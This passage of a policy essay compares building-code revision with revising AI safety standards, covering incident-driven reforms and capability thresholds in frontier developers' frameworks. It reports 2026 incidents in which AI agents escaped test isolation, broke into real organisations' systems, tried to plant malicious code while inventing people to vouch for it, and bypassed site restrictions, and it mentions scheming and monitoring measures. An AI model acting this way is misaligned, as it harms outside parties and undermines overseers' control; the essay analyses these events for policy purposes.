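Whether a state should adopt the latest edition depends on that edition's added benefit divided by its added cost. A study of all five editions would correctly find an average benefit of 11:1, which is total benefits divided by total costs. But a state that already had the fourth edition would lose $500 on each house by adopting the fifth. If each edition had instead avoided $11,000 of losses, the average would be the same and the fifth would be well worth adopting.

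NAHB believes the real codes look more like the table. Its *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) accepts that homes built to any edition of the International Codes suffer much less damage than older homes. But it attributes many of the most significant improvements, such as stronger roof connections and wall bracing, to the editions from 2003 to 2012.

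The Institute's study provides some evidence that useful improvements had not run out by then. It also estimated the effect of exceeding selected requirements of the 2015 codes, for example by raising homes further above flood level, and found savings of $4 for every $1 spent, which is lower than 11:1 but still a good return. However, the researchers applied these measures only where they were cost-effective, and later editions did not necessarily require them. The result shows that worthwhile improvements were available after 2015, but not that the 2018 or 2021 edition was worth its cost.

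There is little evidence about single editions. In 2020 the Institute still listed as an open question how code developers can estimate the benefits of proposed requirements.

### What a longer cycle gives up

*Benefits and Challenges of a Timely Code Adoption Cycle*, an undated white paper from the National Institute of Building Sciences, collects arguments for and against frequent code adoption. The concerns it lists include the time legislation takes, the cost of training, and design software that isn't ready when a new edition appears. Requirements can also go "back and forth" when one edition reverses the last, so people have to retrain twice.

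Regular updates, however, come in smaller steps that are easier to learn, which weakens the argument about training costs. A six-year cycle halves how often people retrain, but each new edition may contain twice as many changes. The more reliable savings come from paying fixed costs, such as hearings and new software, less often, and from giving the committee time to correct its mistakes before they reach builders.

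A longer cycle also keeps new products out of buildings, as NEMA argued about the electrical code. If the old code doesn't allow a new material, its manufacturer can't sell it, or the designer has to spend time persuading an official that it is safe. NRMCA, the concrete industry's trade association, adds that six-year cycles delay applying the lessons of disasters, though its members stand to gain from rules that favour sturdier buildings.

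Participants at a roundtable in 2014 suggested exploring "rolling code adoptions", in which a jurisdiction would adopt changes continuously instead of waiting for a full new edition. That could bring in good changes sooner, but it would give builders even less certainty about which rules apply.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. AI changes so quickly that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. The home builders' argument is about the danger of acting too early. It has some force for AI because early choices can spread. California's SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so a poorly chosen definition in one state could become difficult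 to remove from several.

The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law requires developers to disclose evidence about their practices, which government bodies can check. Such a law can stay the same for some time while developers' practices change.

The comparison with buildings is weaker when considering the harm from delaying a revision. California has about 14.6 million homes and has rarely completed more than 100,000 a year since 2018, so six years of construction under unchanged rules would affect about 4% of its housing. Developers replace frontier models within months, so after a six-year freeze on AI standards, nearly every model in use would have been developed under the frozen standards.

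Replacement also makes mistakes in an AI standard easier to correct. A house built with weak roof connections usually keeps them for decades, but a developer can apply a better requirement to its next model. Replacement doesn't help with irreversible harm, or with models whose weights are already public, since people can keep using their copies. In other cases, trying a requirement and changing it later is less risky for AI than for housing.

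Waiting also produces less useful evidence about AI than about buildings. A committee that spends six years studying how roofs fail in high winds will learn things that apply to the next generation of roofs, but six years of AI safety test results would mostly describe obsolete models. Some lessons would last longer, such as whether companies report incidents honestly or whether outside reviewers catch their errors. The case for revising less often is therefore stronger for reporting duties and review procedures than for particular tests or safeguards.

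Retraining is a smaller problem for AI developers than for builders. NAHB has more than 140,000 members, and most of its builders complete ten or fewer homes a year. SB 53's main duties fall on a few large companies that can hire compliance staff. Outside evaluators and state officials, though, may find frequent changes harder to manage. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and frequent rule changes could make that harder.

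The argument about diminishing returns hardly applies yet. Home builders can point to decades of earlier improvements, but most AI safety standards are in their first few versions, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what they prevent. Anyone who proposes a revision should still be able to explain what the new text would prevent that the old one would not. NAHB asks whether a code change is needed and whether it would solve the problem, and both tests would suit AI standards.

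The concern about who attends the hearings applies more directly to AI. The Carnegie report notes that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. Each revision gives them another chance to influence the text, and few outside groups have the staff to respond to the companies every time.

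## The case for revising after incidents

The home builders object to revisions that nobody can show are needed. That objection is much weaker after an accident, because people can point to a harm that the existing standard did not prevent. Even California's freeze on residential codes has an exception for emergency standards.

Accidents give standard-setters knowledge and create the will to act. A committee that works from forecasts has to guess which of many possible hazards deserve a rule, but investigators of a real accident can trace one hazard from its cause to the injury and see which safeguard was missing. Owners may resist a rule for years because of its cost, then accept it within months once people have died for lack of it.

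A standard changes after an accident only if several things happen in order:

1. Someone reports the event to a body that can act on it.
2. Investigators establish what happened and why the existing rules did not prevent it.
3. They recommend a change to whoever maintains the standard.
4. The committee or government responsible for the text amends it.
5. Legislatures, regulators or companies adopt the new text, and it starts to bind people.

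Different organisations usually carry out these steps, so a recommendation can get lost on the way from one to the next.

### The Station nightclub and interim amendments

On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks ignited foam on the walls of the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. The fire killed 100 people. Three days earlier, 21 people had died in a crush at a club in Chicago.

NFPA's committee on places where crowds gather soon started work on three interim amendments to the Life Safety Code, covering sprinklers in existing nightclubs, trained crowd managers, and events without assigned seats, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NFPA Acts Quickly to Address Nightclub Disasters*. Security Systems News' *R.I. fires sparks sprinkler debate* reported that seven amendments to two codes had been proposed by July and that the Standards Council would decide on them on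 25 July. The new rules took effect on 15 August, less than six months after the fire. They required sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that hold more than 100 people.

Interim amendments skip most stages of an ordinary revision, so a lot depends on NFPA's two tests, technical merit and emergency. A change has technical merit if it is sound and would achieve its purpose. The grounds for an emergency in NFPA's regulations include a previously unknown hazard, a known hazard that the change would reduce, and an error that the committee overlooked. The merit test matters most just after a disaster, when people want to see something done.

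The public can still comment on an interim amendment. In 2023, for example, NFPA announced a consultant's proposed amendment in its May/June newsletter and took comments until 12 July. An interim amendment also automatically becomes a proposal for the next full edition and has to go through the ordinary process. The nightclub rules went through it and became permanent in the 2006 editions. This is a good safeguard against hasty rules, because the committee has to reconsider them once the pressure has eased.

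NFPA acted about two years before the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, finished its investigation. Seven of the ten recommendations in NIST's final report supported and added to changes that Rhode Island and the code bodies had already made. NFPA could act early because engineers had known for decades that sprinklers, the main remedy, control fires in crowded rooms, and the fire created the will to make the owners of existing clubs install them.

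### Hurricane Andrew and Florida's statewide code

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. It destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The damage also exposed inadequate practices that Florida's builders had used for decades.

Florida took much longer to respond than NFPA did after the Station fire. A governor's commission recommended a single statewide code, the legislature approved the idea in 1998, and the Florida Building Code took effect in March 2002, nine and a half years after the storm. Until then, builders in much of the state followed weaker local rules.

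The code worked well. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payments to compare windstorm losses for homes built before and after the code, and found that it reduced losses by up to 72%. Each dollar of added construction cost saved $6 in losses. The added cost paid for itself in about eight years, whereas the energy code that NAHB's chairman criticised would have taken 96 years.

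Homes built under the new code were also newer, and newer roofs may survive storms better regardless of the code, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the two effects. But it is based on actual insurance payouts and measures the effect of one particular reform. Most of the building code estimates in the previous section do neither. Strict local enforcement also reduced losses, but by less than a stronger code did.

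The will to act faded, even though the houses held up. BRINK's *Building for Disaster* reports that by 2017 there were efforts to weaken the Florida code because of construction costs. That same year, Hurricane Harvey led to renewed calls for stronger codes in Texas, which had some of the most lenient in the country.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

A fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people on 3 July 2009. It spread quickly up the outside of the building. At the end of the inquest in March 2013, the coroner asked the government to review Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting England's fire safety regulations. She was particularly concerned about its advice on fire spreading over external walls.

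The responsible minister replied for the government within the 56 days the rules allowed. He said that research already under way would lead to a new edition in 2016 or 2017. The new edition had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when a fire in the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, another London block, killed 72 people.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, found that after the Lakanal House fire, the government department responsible did not treat the coroner's 2013 recommendation as urgent. Ministers wanted fewer regulations, and this so dominated the department's thinking that it delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

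The Grenfell fire created the will to reform, and some changes followed quickly. In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new tall residential buildings, and in 2022 Parliament set up a new building safety regulator. The government has also amended parts of Approved Document B several times. The full review has taken much longer, and more than 13 years have now passed since the coroner's request. The Inquiry recommended that the government review the document and publish a revised version "as soon as possible". The UK government's *Implementation timeline for Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* lists this recommendation as accepted in full and still in progress, with a consultation in 2025 and proposals for changes due in 2026. In its *Progress report May 2026* (2026), the government promises quarterly updates but warns that dates may change.

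### The Therac-25 overdoses

Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Earlier models had hardware that blocked a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. If an operator corrected the settings quickly enough, a flaw in the software could let the machine deliver a far stronger dose than the treatment required.

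US and Canadian regulators made the manufacturer fix the Therac-25, but no public body officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account came from two academics, Leveson and Turner, who published *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) six years after the last overdose. They had to infer much of the story from correspondence and other sources, and they warn that they may have missed some factors.

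General standards for medical software took longer still. In 1996, nine years after the last overdose, the IEC published its first standard for programmable medical equipment. Its standard for the whole life cycle of medical software, IEC 62304, followed in 2006. The accidents were probably only one influence on either standard, since software was spreading through medicine anyway. The mistake behind the accidents also persisted. Thirty years after them, Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still believed software doesn't fail and often used it to replace hardware safety devices.

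### Investigators, recipients and deadlines

People who design accident investigations usually want an investigator who is independent of those involved, a named recipient for each recommendation, and a deadline for that recipient to reply. The four cases only partly support these conditions.

| Case | Independent investigation | Who received the recommendations | Deadline for reply | Time to a changed rule |
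|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station nightclub | NIST, finished in 2005 | Code bodies, states and cities | None | Under 6 months |
| Hurricane Andrew | Governor's commission | Governor and legislature | None | 9½ years |
| Lakanal House | Coroner, finished in 2013 | Government minister | 56 days | No new edition in the 8 years before Grenfell |
| Therac-25 | No official investigation | Nobody officially | None | 9 years to the first IEC standard |

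Lakanal House met all three conditions and had the worst outcome. The minister had to reply within 56 days but had no deadline for revising anything, so he could meet his only legal duty by promising a review. A deadline for the revised text, or at least for a published decision not to revise, would have made the delay much harder to ignore.

The Station case went best even though the code changed before the investigation ended. NFPA had a standing committee, a procedure for urgent amendments, and a Standards Council meeting already scheduled for July. Florida, by contrast, had to create a statewide system before it could write a statewide code. Having a procedure ready may therefore matter as much as the quality of the investigation.

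An independent investigation is still valuable when nobody knows the remedy. The nightclub committee could act without one because sprinklers were a proven remedy, but the Therac-25 accidents involved a kind of failure that few people in medicine understood. Four famous disasters are also a small and unrepresentative sample, and routine corrections after minor accidents may go more smoothly.

### Reporting duties for AI

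California's SB 53 deals mainly with the first step, reporting. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Legislature's analysis says the reports should let the state track severe events and respond to them promptly. Because the deadlines run from discovery, a developer never has to report an incident that nobody notices.

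SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses fall outside this definition. The law also doesn't require an independent investigation of each report or require the developer to revise its framework afterwards.

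New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report an incident. The EU code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss can also give a company grounds to reassess its safety framework before its yearly review is due, even if the model involved belongs to someone else.

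On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, a White House task force declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. The task force called this duty "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that it did not explain how it would enforce the duty or punish companies that failed to comply. When the task force began work that month, with a 120-day deadline, it again told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

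The federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance in October. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it includes many near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Two of the practices are to notify the government and to verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.

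### The incidents of 2026 and the rules that changed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had connected the supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

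The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July, it found that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

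Anthropic changed its written rules within about a month. It asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check the isolation before each test. Every prompt should state which actions are allowed, and a live monitor should end any run that breaks the limits. Anthropic applied the same practices to its own tests.

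Several of these rules closely match what went wrong. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude read in its prompt that it had no internet access, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Under the new practices, a prompt should give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment. At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to believe there was no legitimate way to complete the task. Testers must now confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. The incidents showed that both rules were needed, though a committee could have thought of either in advance.

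Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI had introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. On 1 October, 65 days after the discovery, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. A wider statement on best practice for AI developers followed on 12 October.

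A later disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), prompted the White House's demand. It describes cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites when it should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the July incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

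The August practices applied to cybersecurity tests, where the known accidents had happened. Live web access carried a similar danger in other tests, but Anthropic did not remove it until October. Rules written after an accident tend to fit that accident closely, so someone has to check separately for the same weakness elsewhere.

These changes were much faster than any of the four older cases, but the comparison favors AI because none of these documents is a statute or a formal consensus standard. Companies and AISI changed rules they control, so they needed no public comment or supermajority, and they can reverse the changes just as easily. The federal practices, which are voluntary, took about three months from OpenAI's disclosure.

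The incidents do not clearly fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident either. Nobody died or was injured, and the deception at AISI targeted outsiders, not the developer. Much of what the public knows about the incidents came from voluntary disclosure.

Independent investigation has begun, but it depends on the companies' agreement. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. This provides the kind of outside investigator that the Therac-25 case lacked, but it does not require Anthropic or any standards body to respond to METR's recommendations by a fixed date.

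On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the White House said that six companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused, since the companies and the government were already under pressure to act.

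### Near misses and the first catastrophe

The main objection to waiting for incidents is that the first serious AI accident might be too large to learn from. The Station fire killed 100 people and led to better rules. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, people might not have a similar chance to revise the rules afterwards.

Supporters of incident triggers can reply that near misses provide the same lessons with less harm. The events of 2026 are good evidence for this, because they led to specific new rules without any known deaths. They also revealed that AISI's judgement about open internet access was out of date. AISI had decided with earlier models that the risk was acceptable, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

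How far near misses can be relied on depends on how good the remaining safeguards are. Suppose that a model repeatedly attempts something catastrophic, and that each time the safeguards stop it with probability q, independently of the other attempts. The probability of at least n near misses before the first catastrophe is then

qⁿ

If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, there is a 95% chance of at least five near misses before the first catastrophe. If they stop only half, that chance falls to 3%, and the first attempt is as likely to be a catastrophe as a near miss. Standard-setters therefore get fewer warnings when safeguards are weak, which is when they most need them.

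The value of q may also fall as models improve. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. A long record of near misses could then make the safeguards look more effective against the next model than they would be.

A rule that relies on near misses has to define them broadly enough to catch early signs, but revising the text after each one would be impractical. Each near miss could instead trigger a prompt review and a published decision, and any changes would still have to pass something like NFPA's two tests. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident would be a reasonable starting point because it depends on what the agent did rather than whether anyone was hurt.

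Some hazards may give no useful near misses. A test agent that attacks a website leaves a record its operators can study, but someone who uses a model to design a biological weapon might leave no visible sign until the weapon works. For hazards like that, standard-setters need a trigger they can measure before anything goes wrong.

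## The case for revising when AI capabilities cross a threshold

A developer can test how much help a model gives with a weapon or a cyberattack before anyone misuses it. If danger grows with a model's capabilities, a rule tied to those capabilities can tighten before anyone is hurt. Under a yearly schedule, the change may come too late, because a large jump in capability may happen just after a review.

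Tying rules to capability also addresses part of the home builders' complaint. Developers whose models stay below the threshold don't pay for safeguards they don't need, and those whose models cross it can read in advance what they will have to do. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. That agreement is easier to reach before a company has a finished model waiting for release.

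The argument treats capability as a stand-in for risk, which is only roughly right. A model's danger also depends on how easily thieves can copy it and how much time defenders have had to prepare. A capability trigger also won't work if the tests miss the capability.

### From if-then commitments to the current frameworks

The evaluation group METR proposed in 2023 that companies base their safety policies on capability thresholds, according to its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Holden Karnofsky, who later worked at Anthropic, gave the promises in such policies their usual name, "if-then commitments," in a 2024 report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay its work until they are.

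Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't have the safeguards ready before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to write similar policies. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of which had capability thresholds.

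Developers have revised these documents often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions up to April 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts nine from Anthropic, five of them from 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has capability thresholds, but crossing one now has different consequences. The company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It commits to delay development only in limited situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, though he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

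### How a capability trigger works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the mechanism in the most detail. For cyberattacks, it works like this:

1. **Define the capability.** The company starts from foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need. Its critical level for cyber is enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
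2. **Choose the tests.** Staff run "early warning evaluations" based on specific attack scenarios. They give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, since a real attacker would do the same.
3. **Set a warning level.** An "alert threshold" sits below the critical level. It should flag any model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
4. **Assess.** When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company judges how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed.
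5. **Act.** The company draws up a response plan. For a model at the critical level, the framework recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Before releasing the model, the company must also make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it.

If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold.

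The third step involves some arithmetic. Suppose that capability grows at a rate r, that the company runs a full assessment every T years, and that it needs L years to put stronger safeguards in place. A model could be just under the warning level at one assessment and keep improving until the next one, and then while the company builds the safeguards. The warning level therefore has to be below the threshold by at least

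r × (T + L)

If capabilities rise by about 14 points a year, as in Epoch AI's trend, and a company tests every six months and needs three months to prepare safeguards, the gap has to cover nine months of progress, or 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points. In practice, the company would need a measure specific to cyberattacks, and the gap should be wider than this because progress comes in jumps. If progress speeds up, the company has to widen the gap or test more often. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company "may" do either but is not required to.

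### Measurement combined with a calendar

The interval between assessments doesn't have to be fixed. Anthropic's earlier policy tied it partly to effective compute, which combines the number of operations used to train a model with improvements in method:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here means how much more each operation achieves than it did with older methods. In the current policy's example baseline, compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold.

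From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment once effective compute had risen fourfold, or once six months of improvements made after a model's main training had accumulated. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in less than four months, so the compute threshold would come first. The six-month limit therefore caps the time between assessments, and the compute threshold shortens it when progress is fast.

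Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a similar rule. Its framework calls for assessments every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how performance is measured, since a model that scores 20% on a test cannot improve its score sixfold.

Anthropic's current policy no longer uses the fourfold trigger, which appears only in the changelog. The policy instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days of that finding. The policy still combines scheduled reports with capability triggers, but Anthropic now judges for itself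 what counts as significant.

Anthropic had trouble meeting the numbers in its original policy. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one led to rushed work. The original policy called for a sixfold buffer between the tests and the threshold, which would have covered a fourfold rise with room to spare. Anthropic could not establish that buffer with confidence and relied on rough predictions.

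These problems are a reason to use round numbers cautiously, but not to abandon them. An outsider with the company's records can check whether effective compute has quadrupled, but would struggle to check whether a model is "significantly more capable."

### Stepping up a safeguard and rewriting the standard

A building code might require sprinklers in any building above a certain height. That rule applies to a new, taller building without any change to the code. But if builders start using a material the code doesn't cover, somebody has to write a new rule. People discussing AI thresholds often confuse these two situations.

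Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required stronger safeguards for more capable models without the policy itself having to be revised. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If they had passed one, Anthropic first had to put a stronger set of safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need even more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. The table lists them alongside the main triggers in the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks.

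| Developer | Trigger | What the developer must do | Effect on the framework's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model crosses a capability threshold | Report on it and apply the planned protections | None |
| Anthropic | A released model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Publish an analysis of its risks | None |
| OpenAI | High capability | Have safeguards before release, and security controls during development | None |
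| OpenAI | Critical capability | Have safeguards during development too | None |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | Assess it and prepare a response plan | None, though the company may move the alert threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A year passes, or there are reasonable grounds to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it | Review the framework | Possible revision |

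All the capability triggers in the table change how a company treats a model. Only the last row can lead to a revision of the standard itself. A sudden jump in capability might be reasonable grounds for a review, but the company decides whether it is.

Anthropic also used to have triggers for revising its policy. An early commitment required it to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In March 2025 it replaced this with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. That promise now appears only in the current policy's changelog.

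The EU code of practice contains an implicit trigger for revision. Under Measure 4.1, which METR's survey reproduces, companies must define measurable risk tiers for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company must therefore add another above it. This is useful because it makes the company think about the next danger while that danger is still some way off.

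A safety standard also needs revising when it leaves out a danger. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, written when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Tests of its later model o1 found signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. The framework didn't cover scheming, so there was no threshold for o1 to cross.

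Even policies that tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds now leave some details to be decided later. Anthropic found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future levels, so its recommendations describe the argument a developer should be able to make about safety. Google DeepMind may choose the specific measures when a model reaches a threshold. This lets both companies use the latest knowledge, which matters in a field that changes this quickly. But they lose much of the benefit of agreeing in advance, because they will be deciding which safeguards are enough when they have a model they want to release.

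### Two thresholds reached in 2026

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity had its first real use in August 2026. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

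OpenAI began to tighten its safeguards more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary. Waiting for certainty would have left a dangerous model under weaker controls during that time. Acting early also took more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

Constantin also reported, on 18 August, that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which the definition of Critical did not require. The company had also just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as evidence of growing risk, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have prompted the rewrite. A rewrite was sensible in any case, because the framework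 had no level above Critical for an even more dangerous successor.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply, and the company acknowledges in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way AI can meet it is by doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 to clarify that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the wording again to exclude a case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

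Flaws in a threshold's definition tend to show up as models approach the threshold, so some rewriting at that stage is reasonable. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects the definition or conveniently loosens it.

On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, basing this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

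A trigger based on forecasts gives the earliest warning, but its consequences are less clear. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold. Whether that duty applies yet is debatable if the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to revise anything in response to the finding.

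### A shared list of precursor capabilities

Companies also define similar thresholds differently, so two companies could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind's is whether the help adds expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

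Pistillo proposes replacing these thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model can't deceive its overseers about a test unless it can recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators can test a narrow skill more precisely than a general ability to cause severe harm, and each new skill they detect gives an earlier warning.

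Google DeepMind took a step in this direction with its April 2026 framework, which added "tracked" levels below its critical ones. A model reaches one of these levels when it knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out that it could undermine human control. The company must then carry out periodic risk assessments. But this is still one company's own definition.

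Pistillo wants bodies such as ISO, NIST or CEN-CENELEC to write the shared list and update it regularly, so that company policies and laws can refer to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start by building agreement among developers. Formal standardisation would give outsiders a say and let them compare companies, but it would be slow. The best models would gain almost nine points on Epoch AI's index during ISO's 32 weeks of voting and comment periods.

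A model could also reach the dangerous capability by a route that skips some of the listed skills. A list of precursors would work better as an early warning before the existing thresholds are reached than as a replacement for them.

### Compute thresholds that keep moving

Legislatures often use compute to decide which developers a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is a cruder measure than capability, but a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can verify it.

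Compute thresholds go out of date as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year. A threshold meant to catch that capability would then have to fall by about a quarter every three months.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that government offices or standards bodies regularly revisit both the thresholds and the rules on what to count, for instance quarterly or every six months. Developers can train a model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If the rules count only the final training run, a developer can stay below the threshold by leaving out the compute that went into the stronger model. Casper and his colleagues would count the stronger model's compute, but would exempt work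 done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of it.

Quarterly reviews are realistic for accounting rules, where a regulator may only need to close a loophole. Changing the threshold itself every quarter would cause more trouble, because a training run can last for months and a developer might start one below the threshold and finish above it. Legislatures also can't amend statutes that often, so an agency would need the power to change the threshold, a power that California's legislators left out of SB 53.

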